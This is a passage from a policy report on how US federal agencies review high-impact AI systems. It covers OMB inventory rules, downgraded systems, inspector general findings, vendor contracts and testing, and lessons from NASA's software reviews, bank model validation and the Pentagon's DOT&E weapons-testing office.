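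Even a complete set of answers would reveal little about the quality of the reviews. When OMB asks whether anyone has conducted an independent review, agencies select an answer from a list. The form has no field for who the reviewer was, how long the work took, what the reviewer found, or whether the agency changed anything.

Suppose the benefits agency's reviewer spends an hour on the fraud model's impact assessment and has no comments. At a second agency, a reviewer spends a month on a similar model and finds that the fraud labels are incomplete, but the manager launches the model anyway. At a third, the reviewer finds the same gap and the developers fix it. All three can give the same answer in the inventory. If the second reviewer's objection had delayed the launch, that agency would have had to report that its review was still in progress, and it would have looked worse than the first.

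### Systems that lost the high-impact label

An agency can also meet the deadline by deciding that a system is not high-impact. In April, the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records-management system. VA kept the label on four deployed systems but retired them or moved them back to an earlier stage, which also released them from the requirements.

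Some of these changes may be right. A general office assistant like Copilot does not obviously decide anyone's rights or benefits, and withdrawing a system that is not ready is what the rule is supposed to achieve.

Across the government, agencies reported 110 AI uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agencies decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one for every four that kept the label. Brookings matched entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies downgraded 32 uses from the stricter category, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department, moved eight up, and left 175 unchanged. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency reasoned that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The 2024 rules also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome,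 so some of these systems may have lost the label without changing.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be hard to tell whether an AI tool that informs a person's decision is the principal basis for it. It would be easier to ask whether the tool is part of the decision process. By that test, the benefits agency's fraud model would clearly need a review.

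When an agency downgrades an AI tool, the public can also lose information about it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS updated its inventory in late July, almost four months after the deadline. CBP decided that a mobile tool for confirming travelers' identities was no longer high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the answers about safeguards that it had published. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," said Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology.

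Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), also part of DHS, moved a license-plate reader from deployment back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, which had all read "in progress". ICE also revealed that a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the earlier inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards of openness.

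Some changes went the other way. DHS added the high-impact label to a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration and published information on its safeguards. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to evade immigration authorities while their cases were pending. An independent review may have led to that decision, or the tool may not have been useful. The inventory doesn't give the reason, so the retirement can't be counted as a success for the review process.

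### What inspectors general found

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can check the agencies' AI inventories. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, reported no high-impact AI. In September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

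The inspector general also found that SBA's inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January for a fraud-prevention pilot. The inspector general disagreed with SBA managers, who said the use was not high-impact, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

The benefits agency's managers could make the same argument about their own fraud model. An agency that takes this view is also unlikely to ask its Chief AI Officer to certify the system as an exempt pilot.

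SBA paused all its AI in March 2025 while it revised its policies. GAO found that the pause still covered everything except seven pilot or pre-pilot projects a year later. SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include convening the board and creating a process to identify high-impact uses.

VA's inspector general found governance issues with two general-purpose AI chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which VA allowed clinical staff to use with patients' health information. In a sample of prompts that staff shared, the most common clinical tasks were drafting notes and summarising a patient's care, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*. A summary that left out a drug allergy could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong medicine.

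VA's AI work in health care depended on "an informal collaboration" between its Chief AI Officer and the acting director of its National AI Institute, MeriTalk reported in January 2026. Neither official had consulted VA's National Center for Patient Safety before authorising the chat tools. VA's inspector general warned that month that the health service had no formal process for reporting and tracking the risks of generative AI. Without one, VA could not easily know how often the tools made dangerous mistakes.

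The VA inspector general's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. According to TechTarget, it recommended that VA define which clinical uses of the chat tools are acceptable and consider applying the safeguards it already uses for other high-impact tools, such as one that drafts notes from conversations with patients. It also recommended that VA add AI risks to its existing patient-safety programs.

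Technical leaders were in charge of VA's chat tools, but the team lacked specialists in how medical care goes wrong, so more AI developers might not have helped. After the January warning, VA gave its patient-safety center a representative on the subcommittee that assesses AI in its health service.

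## What changes when the developers work for a vendor?

Contractors work on most of the AI that federal agencies put into use. More than 1,600 entries in the 2025 inventories describe how the system was developed, and Brookings found that contractors had developed about 63 percent of those systems, either alone or with agency staff. The contractors' share was about half among systems not yet deployed and 72 percent among deployed ones.

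These shares are rough, because most entries don't identify the developer. They may also understate how much agencies buy. FedScoop reported that some agencies list commercial AI products in a separate inventory. It also quoted OMB official Eric Ueland as saying that more than three quarters of major agencies had each given a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

Brookings offers two explanations for the difference between new and deployed systems. Agencies may be building more for themselves, or they may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to run them at full scale. In the second case, the employee who built the prototype might understand the finished product better than anyone else in the agency. But OMB's rule on independent review would probably exclude that employee from reviewing it, since the vendor's version is based on their work.

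### What the agency can no longer see

Suppose the benefits agency buys its fraud model from a company. The company's engineer knows how the claims in the training data got their labels and which failures the company has already fixed. If the engineer worked for the agency, a manager could tell them to spend an afternoon answering a reviewer's questions. With a vendor, the agency can insist on this only if the contract provides for it, and the engineer answers to an employer that wants the contract renewed. The company may also treat the training data, the code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as trade secrets.

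A vendor can also change what it supplies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies. In one, GSA bought software to track building maintenance and received a customer-service chatbot it had not asked for. GAO found that agencies can get new features faster this way, but that accepting them without contract terms on AI increases the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

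### Testing a model from the outside

If an agency cannot see inside a vendor's system, the Executive Office of the President suggests that it query the system and observe the outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and receive the results.

An agency can learn a lot about a fraud model by querying it. If investigators have checked a random batch of old claims, the agency can run that batch through the model and calculate the recall and the false alarms itself. It can compare the results for different groups of claimants. It can also submit the same claim twice with one detail altered, such as the address, to see whether the score changes.

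Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose the model wrongly flags people who live in homeless shelters, and one claim in 1,000 comes from a shelter. A test of 500 random claims has a 61 percent chance of including no shelter claims. The agency would need to test about 3,000 claims for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A developer who remembered the problem could tell the agency, which could then confirm it with a few queries.

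Outputs also don't show what data the vendor trained the model on, which matters if it included the test data. Suppose the model's true recall is 60 percent, but it has in effect memorised half of the frauds in the agency's test. It flags all of those and 60 percent of the rest, so the agency measures a recall of 80 percent. The Executive Office of the President encourages agencies to check that vendors are not training their systems on the test data.

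If the agency hands over its evaluation data, the vendor tests its own model. Suppose the agency sends a set of claims that includes 100 known frauds, 20 of them with missing wage records. The model flags 64 of the 80 frauds with complete records but only six of the other 20, so its recall is 70 percent. A vendor that excludes the incomplete records as unusable would report 80 percent. It might also choose a threshold that makes the results look better, or test a newer version than the one the agency will receive. An honest vendor could do any of these things for ordinary technical reasons, and an agency that saw only a summary would not know it had done them.

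The agency can take away much of this freedom by sending the vendor the claims without the fraud labels, requiring a score for every claim, and calculating the recall itself. It then has to trust that the scores came from the product it is buying, though it can check this later by running some of the same claims through the live system. It also needs new claims for its next test, because the vendor has now seen these.

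### Writing access into the contract

Federal procurement policy favors tests that the agency controls. Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, the vendor should not have access to the data that an agency uses for an independent evaluation. That data should also be as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use.

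This is hard to reconcile with OMB's other memorandum of the same day, which allows agencies to send evaluation data to the vendor. An agency could satisfy both by running the vendor's model inside its own network. OMB asks agencies to consider setting up such an environment when they test competing bids. Some vendors may refuse to let their model leave their own servers, and the agency would then have to decide whether it wants the product enough to accept weaker evidence.

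M-25-22 also covers what happens after the purchase. Its main terms on testing and changes differ in strength.

| Contract term | How firmly OMB asks for it |
|---|---|
| The agency can regularly monitor and evaluate the system, for example every quarter | Required |
| The vendor gives the agency the access and time to complete an independent evaluation | Required, unless the agency lets the vendor do the testing |
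| The contract describes the vendor's own testing, and the agency may share the methods and results internally | Required |
| A new version must meet performance standards, or the vendor returns to the old one | Encouraged |
| The vendor gives notice before adding AI features | Agencies should consider it |

The exception in the second row is large. OMB lets agencies leave the testing to the vendor "when most appropriate" but doesn't define the phrase. The agency must then monitor the work closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". For the benefits model, those results would need to include at least a score for every claim, the threshold, the version number and a list of any records the vendor left out.

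Documents matter as much as tests, because the agency has to describe the training data in its AI impact assessment. If the agency expects a high-impact use, it must tell bidders which documents they will have to supply. OMB advises agencies to ask for enough information to complete the assessment. OMB does not require vendors of commercial products to hand over their code or weights, but it lists rights to code and models produced under a contract as one way to avoid depending on a single vendor.

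The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from about October 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them. It excludes common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor.

Agencies have found these terms difficult to add later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a generative AI tool to help communities write plans to reduce damage from natural disasters. It could not award a new contract in time, so it used an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could include. FEMA officials told GAO that as a result they could not require the vendor to do further testing to improve the tool.

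The Defense Department had similar trouble with Maven, a program that uses AI to find potential military targets in images. The department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements so that it could get the technology quickly. Officials then could not hold vendors to account for their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts, and they have tried several vendors on small contracts before committing to larger ones.

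Standard contract terms could help agencies avoid some of these problems. In late September 2026, GSA issued a clause for purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend the model's use at any time. The contractor must tell the government within seven days if a material change makes the model's outputs significantly more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or degrades its performance.

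According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those users accept with a click. Without this override, a vendor's standard terms could restrict testing. The contractor must also provide documentation and technical help when compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model.

The duty to report changes has a weakness, because the vendor is the first to judge whether a change has made the model worse. An agency that never runs its own tests may have no reason to question that judgment. The clause also covers only language models, so it would not apply if the benefits agency bought a conventional fraud-scoring model.

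### Vendor engineers inside government

An agency can also bring the vendor's staff into its offices. The software company Palantir is well known for its "forward-deployed engineers", who work alongside customers and adapt the product to their needs. An engineer in the claims office would see how investigators use the flags and could explain an odd result on the spot. But the engineer would still work for the vendor, and the criminal law on federal employees' conflicts of interest generally doesn't cover contractors' staff.

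The main safeguard applies to companies. Under the long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal contracts, a contractor has an "organizational conflict of interest" when its other activities or relationships could impair its objectivity or give it an unfair competitive advantage. The text bars agencies from hiring a company to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity", though an agency's head can waive the rule. The government is now rewriting the whole regulation, so contracting staff need to check the current wording.

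Under this rule, the benefits agency could not simply pay its vendor to compare the vendor's fraud model with a rival's. The rule helps less if the vendor's engineer joins review meetings under the contract to supply the model, because the agency has not hired the company as an evaluator. Yet the engineer may be the only person in the room who can interpret the results. The agency would have to use the contract or its own review procedure to limit the engineer's role.

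Someone on loan from a company faces tighter limits. The Defense Department can take private-sector employees on temporary assignment while their companies continue to pay them. By law, they count as department employees under the main conflict-of-interest statutes, and they may not see nonpublic information that is commercially valuable to their company. The restriction on information protects competitors, but it also keeps these employees from seeing many of the documents that a reviewer of AI products would need.

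Industry recruits, such as those in the US Tech Force, become federal employees. It is a crime for a federal employee to take a substantial part in a contract or similar matter that affects their own finances, unless a waiver or exemption applies. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of a company they have arranged to rejoin. Ethics rules generally keep new employees out of matters involving a former employer for a year, although the agency can authorise an exception. A recruit on a two-year term who had sold their shares and had no job waiting could therefore review their old company's product in the second year.

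Detachment 201, a unit of the US Army Reserve created in June 2025, is a more contentious arrangement. The Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. Critics objected that the executives' companies sold technology to the military or hoped to. The Defense Department awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to four leading AI companies that summer, according to GAO, and OpenAI was one of them.

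The Army replied that the officers would not work on projects involving their employers or share information with them. These restrictions address the most obvious conflicts, such as an executive choosing their own company's product, but do less to prevent conflicts in general advice. An officer who persuades the Army to use more chatbots may help their company without mentioning it, and the criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to particular matters rather than broad policy.

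Recusal also deprives the government of much of the expertise it wanted. An engineer from the benefits agency's vendor knows the fraud model better than anyone but should not judge it. They could review other companies' models, but if those compete with their employer's products, they again have a conflict of interest. They would be most useful reviewing systems in a different line of business.

### Hiring an outside auditor

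Auditors could be another source of skill. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which private companies and nonprofits check the safety and security claims of firms that build the most advanced AI. They want to keep firms from "grading their own homework" without relying entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility.

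Auditors could plausibly build skills that an agency can't. An auditor who examines many models a year sees the same mistakes repeatedly and can keep specialists busy. The benefits agency might buy one fraud model every five years, which is too little work to attract or train them.

But an auditor with paying clients has interests too. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They would also standardize terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favorable auditor, and require a cooling-off period for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. Auditors should also be able to set their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. An agency could help by choosing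 and paying the auditor itself.

The proposal also depends on access that auditors mostly lack today. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and the lowest matches the best current practice. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems.

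Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the field's growth. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and they also propose a body to oversee the auditors.

Such an audit might establish that a language-model company guards its models against theft and tests new versions carefully. For a benefits agency, the more serious limitation is that the audit would not show whether a tool built on one of those models misreads the wage records of seasonal workers in the agency's claims. The agency could hire an auditor to test that too, but OMB would still require a reviewer from within the agency. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of procurement, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defense. Someone in the agency would then have to write the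 requirement and understand the auditor's report.

### Staff who can question a vendor

Agencies have been short of people with AI expertise for some time. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), which drew on interviews with current and former government employees and outside experts, found that agencies had limited capacity to evaluate AI systems and vendors, and did too little monitoring after signing a contract. Two years later, officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed described access to experts as a problem. At VA, officials buying a system to help process veterans' benefit claims said they struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise.

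A right to test every quarter is of little use to an agency that has no one to design the test. The benefits agency could buy its model, its computing and even its audits, but it would still need someone to keep the labelled claims away from the vendor and ask why 20 records had disappeared from the results. That person would need to know what recall means and how the agency's claims are labelled, which an outsider is unlikely to know, but would not need to be able to build a fraud model.

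Agencies can share some of the testing. GSA runs a platform called USAi that gives agencies access to several companies' language models, and it tests those models repeatedly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. A small agency could use the results to narrow its choice. But NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the systems are so varied and complex, so the agency would still have to try the model on its own cases.

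FEMA's experience suggests what staff can learn about a model from its outputs. The agency bought a system that looked for disaster damage in aerial images, and its officials found that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. GAO reports that they told the vendor about these problems but did not document them. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, and its staff elsewhere in the country could use the same contract without knowing about either problem.

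## How do spaceflight, banking and defence keep expert reviewers independent?

FEMA's staff found faults in their damage-detection model and told the vendor, but they left no record for colleagues who might use it next. NASA's software reviewers must log the faults they find in a mission's software and track each one until someone closes it. Large banks and the Defense Department also have experts check systems that other experts built. NASA, the banks and the Defense Department had such reviews long before OMB wrote its AI rules, and they give reviewers different amounts of access, independence and power.

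### NASA's software reviewers

NASA runs a program of independent verification and validation (IV&V) for its most important software. Verification means checking that software meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it solves the right problem. For the benefits agency's fraud model, verification might mean confirming that it reaches the recall its managers asked for, while validation would mean checking whether it finds all kinds of fraud or only the kinds investigators already looked for.

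One NASA facility does these reviews unless the agency approves another provider. Its methods follow IEEE 1012, a general engineering standard for checking software. *SWE-141*, a chapter of NASA's software engineering handbook, requires three kinds of independence.

| Kind of independence | What NASA requires | How the benefits agency could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Reviewers took no part in developing the software | The data scientist who trained the fraud model reviews it |
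| Managerial | Reviewers have a separate chain of command and decide what to analyse, how and when | The developers' manager allows two days for the review |
| Financial | The development organisation does not control the review budget | The fraud program pays for the review and can cut it |

OMB's rule for civilian AI requires only technical independence. Boeing managed and paid its authorized representatives, so they lacked managerial and financial independence. NASA also bars reviewers who belong to a company associated with the developer. Under NASA's rule, the benefits agency could not use its vendor's staff as reviewers, even if they had never worked on the fraud model.

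NASA reviews only some of its software this way. A project qualifies if it carries people, costs more than $1 billion or involves significant radioactive material. Projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper ones with high priority, qualify if their payload is in one of the two classes for which NASA accepts the least risk. The head of a mission directorate, which runs a group of missions, can add other projects. An earlier version of the rule gave this choice to NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, so the decision is now made closer to the people responsible for delivering the missions.

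Within a project, reviewers concentrate on software that is likely to contain hidden defects and could do serious harm if it failed. They negotiate a plan with the project, and NASA's safety authority must agree to it.

The reviewers examine requirements, designs, source code and test results. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) tells them to settle their access to proprietary and classified material in the plan. They should also consider asking for access to the project's records of issues and risks. At the benefits agency, such records might have shown that an early version of the fraud model had flagged residents of the homeless shelter.

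Reviewers also join the developers' technical meetings and code inspections, because faults cost more to fix once the design is settled. NASA encourages them to exchange technical knowledge with the developers, but also tells them to write down their own understanding of the system, its goals and its operating conditions, so they can judge the software without relying only on the developers' account.

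The reviewers report their findings to the project's managers, engineers and software assurance staff. At major milestones, they assess whether the project has met the criteria for moving on. They can also report without going through the project manager. According to *Bill Jackson*, a Tech Briefs interview about the program, they report at the project's final readiness review and then again to NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief.

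The reviewers can recommend against proceeding, but others decide. NASA's safety chief must approve proposals to reduce the review, which gives the reviewers some protection against a project that wants less scrutiny. If NASA's central budget cannot cover a qualifying project, the project must pay for the review itself or get a waiver. Paying for it could weaken the reviewers' financial independence, unless someone outside the project controls the money.

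The evidence that independent verification and validation (IV&V) works is mostly anecdotal. NASA reports that people were still finding problems well into operations on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, though both had the agency's best engineers. It credits new perspectives and methods with revealing faults that could have had severe consequences, including for crew safety.

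The benefit of independent review is hard to measure because NASA doesn't fly the same mission with and without reviewers. It also assigns them to its riskiest projects, so reviewed missions could fail more often than others even if the reviews helped. Counting the faults reviewers found wouldn't settle the question either, because the developers might have caught some of them later.

The program has also faced schedule and budget pressure. In a 1993 study of Shuttle software, the National Academies said reviewers should cover more when software changes are large and deadlines are critical. They warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce coverage instead.

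### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. In April 2026, three federal regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance on these models from 2011. They also withdrew older guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

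Both versions rely on "effective challenge". In 2011 this meant critical analysis by informed people with the incentive, skill and standing to force changes. Under the current definition, reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The definition no longer lists incentives, but the regulators still warn of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them.

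At the benefits agency, a procurement lawyer wouldn't know enough to challenge the fraud model, and the developer's teammate wouldn't be independent. A new analyst from another bureau might have both the expertise and the independence but give up when a senior manager disagreed. NASA's three kinds of independence don't address this lack of standing. The Boeing representatives who asked about MCAS had the expertise, but their questions didn't change the design enough to prevent the crashes.

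Banks can use their own staff or outsiders as validators. Validation has three parts, which for a fraud model might go as follows:

- **Conceptual soundness:** The validator examines the choice of data and assumptions, including the assumption that every claim without a fraud label is honest.
- **Outcomes analysis:** The validator compares the model's scores with what investigators later found.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** Staff check whether the model still works when claimants or their circumstances change.

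Developers can do much of the testing. Under the 2011 guidance, they could also do some of the validation if independent staff reviewed it critically. Under the current guidance, developers and users may test a model together. Validators then judge the quality and extent of the testing and run more tests if needed. The fraud model's developer could therefore calculate its recall and explain the labels, and the validator would decide whether the calculation was good enough or the agency had to investigate a random sample of claims.

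The regulators let banks decide which department validators work in and whom they report to. According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review" rather than on organisational structure. That is reasonable, since a separate department can still approve everything it receives. But it is much harder for outsiders to find out whether a review was rigorous than to see from an organisation chart whether the reviewer works for the developer's manager. Where a bank's internal auditors are involved, they generally check the validators' work without repeating it.

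A vendor may withhold a model's code and data from a bank, but the bank should still learn how the model works and check its results against real outcomes.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model earlier, but it should tell the people involved about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance does not give validators a veto, so their influence depends on the standing the bank gives them.

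The bank pays its validators, so they don't have the financial independence that NASA requires. This may matter less in banking, because a bank that trusts a bad lending model can lose its own money. But the guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which gives the bank less reason to consider harm to others. If a benefits agency wrongly stops a payment, the claimant suffers most of the harm, and the agency may even appear to have saved money. A benefits agency that copied the banks' system would have to include harm to claimants in its definition of risk.

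The guidance is also weaker than its reputation might suggest. Regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They cite 15 years of supervisory experience, but the guidance gives no figures on errors that validators caught or losses that banks avoided.

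The revised guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". They plan to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026). The benefits agency could borrow the banks' approach for its fraud model, which makes statistical predictions, but the approach would be less useful for a chatbot.

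### A weapons tester that reports to Congress

The Defense Department tests weapons in two ways. In developmental testing, the people building a weapon look for faults and fix them as they go. In operational testing, troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. For the fraud model, a developmental test might run the model on old claims, while an operational test would give its flags to ordinary investigators with a normal caseload.

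Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 after scandals over the testing of weapons, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The military services carry out operational tests, and DOT&E approves the test plans and writes its own evaluations. The director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, so neither a weapon's program manager nor the service that wants it controls the final report.

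DOT&E can reject a test plan. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it approved 87 individual plans that fiscal year and rejected one, because the program had too few resources to check that its simulations were realistic. Its evaluations inform other officials, who decide whether to buy or field a weapon.

Its record gives better evidence of independence than the available accounts of NASA or the banks, because it often reports bad news.

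| DOT&E's finding | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in its missions | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable for use, including reliability and safety | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Able to survive attack, including cyberattack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Over nine years, DOT&E found that almost half the systems it assessed were not fully effective, so it was clearly willing to disappoint the services. The 2025 figures could be due to chance rather than worse weapons. If every system had a 53 percent chance of being effective, four or fewer out of 11 would pass about one time in five. The figures also don't show how many faults the program managers already knew about, or how many they later fixed.

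### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

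Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defense official who put the staff at 94, including military personnel. On either count, the order removed more than half the office. It also ended the contractors' support within seven days.

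Former officials were divided on how much the staff cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing-oversight office, would matter. They told Defense One that the quality of the office's second opinions might fall, but that safety might not suffer because the services would still run their own tests (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025).

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. The officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They warned that troops might receive weapons with undocumented faults. These officers have an interest in a larger office, but the staffing figures support their account. DOT&E's list of programs fell by about a third, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in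 2025, while its civilian positions fell by about three quarters.

Some programs left the list because the department had cancelled or merged them, and others because DOT&E had decided they no longer needed oversight. Many newer programs are not on it. In February 2026 the list covered only 15 of about 110 programs on a faster route to fielding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E's officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests, much as a civilian agency can avoid a review by deciding that its AI is not high-impact.

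The office also lost access and standing. When Hegseth ended the contractors' support, he cut off a research organisation that managed the department's raw test data, and DOT&E's access to the data was disrupted for about two months. The cuts also removed the senior civilian deputies. According to a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), GAO found that those deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs.

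The lawmakers wrote that the department had still given no analysis to justify the cuts, and they asked it to reverse them. They also objected that DOT&E had taken its annual reports off its public website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that they wanted the reports back because the reports show the public whether major weapons are safe and effective. Without them, outsiders can't tell as easily whether a smaller office is finding fewer faults.

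DOT&E has regained some staff positions. GAO's breakdown by area adds up to 45 civilian positions in January 2026, up from 30 after the cuts. Congress has also required the department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. DOT&E was still studying its workforce and workload in June 2026.

### Can the office test AI?

DOT&E finds it easier to identify what it needs for testing AI than to obtain it. In its annual report, it calls for experts in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI systems, and for cyber testers who understand AI-based attack and defence. It also plans to study where recent cuts have left gaps in testing expertise across the department.

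Developmental testers face a similar problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging while the models keep changing. The department issued a guidebook on this testing in February 2025, but it cannot replace missing staff. Oliverio reported that the department's Responsible AI office was also short of people.

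DOT&E also wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from all of them in its evaluations. This could reveal faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. GAO had recommended in December 2025 that the department involve testers earlier, and NASA already involves its reviewers early.

But DOT&E would rely more on data that builders collected. If a contractor tested a target-recognition model only in clear weather, for example, its data would contain no failures in fog. An independent evaluator would have to notice the omission and ask for another test. A larger staff with more AI expertise would be better able to do that, so the cuts make the plan riskier.

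### Where civilian AI differs

In all three fields, builders test their own work and explain it to reviewers who did not build it, and those reviewers judge the evidence. The reviewers rarely make the final decision. NASA's reviewers and DOT&E can take their findings to someone above the project, while a bank's validators need managers who will listen. Without changing any findings, an organisation can weaken any of these arrangements by giving reviewers less time, money or staff.

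Civilian agencies could copy much of this, but their AI changes more after approval than most of what these reviewers were set up to check. A fraud model can get worse with no change to its code because fraudsters change their methods, and a vendor can replace the language model behind a chatbot. NASA reviewers do assess some changes during a mission, such as updates to a Mars lander's landing software, which may be unfinished at launch. Before the cuts, DOT&E had planned to test systems "built to change over time" throughout their lives, according to a presentation published by SERC (2024), a systems engineering research centre. Civilian agencies would need similar repeat reviews, which M-25-21 does not clearly require.

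Many AI systems also cost too little to fall under a rule like NASA's, whose thresholds start at $250 million for projects without special priority. The Small Business Administration's fraud-prevention contract with Palantir was worth $300,000. Yet a cheap model can flag thousands of people. The banks' approach suits these systems better because it scales the review to a model's purpose and its effect on decisions. A civilian version would take into account the number of people affected as well as the money involved.

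Staffing the reviews would be feasible. If each of the 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventories took one person a month to review, about 37 full-time reviewers could examine them all in a year. At three months each, the government would need about 111. Repeat reviews would require more, and these figures exclude more than 3,000 other uses of AI.

Finding people with the right knowledge would be harder. Someone who can judge a tool for reading colonoscopies may know nothing about unemployment claims, and DOT&E's officers have described the trouble with assigning experts to unfamiliar systems. Testing AI also takes different expertise from managing it, which is why the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommended that the Air Force appoint a senior champion for AI testing who is not its chief data and AI officer.

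## How can an agency use its developers without letting them judge their own work?

Unlike NASA, large banks and the Defense Department, civilian agencies have no settled way of using developers' knowledge while having someone else evaluate their work. Researchers have proposed several approaches, which differ mostly in where they place the evaluator.

### Proposals for who should judge

When OMB was drafting its 2024 rules, Stanford RegLab asked it to put the staff who run programs day to day on AI governance boards. It also wanted agencies to be able to appoint outside experts, as temporary government employees or on loan, because many agencies had nobody who understood subjects such as generative AI. RegLab hoped most of any new money would go to internal talent, since it thought the government already relied too much on vendors.

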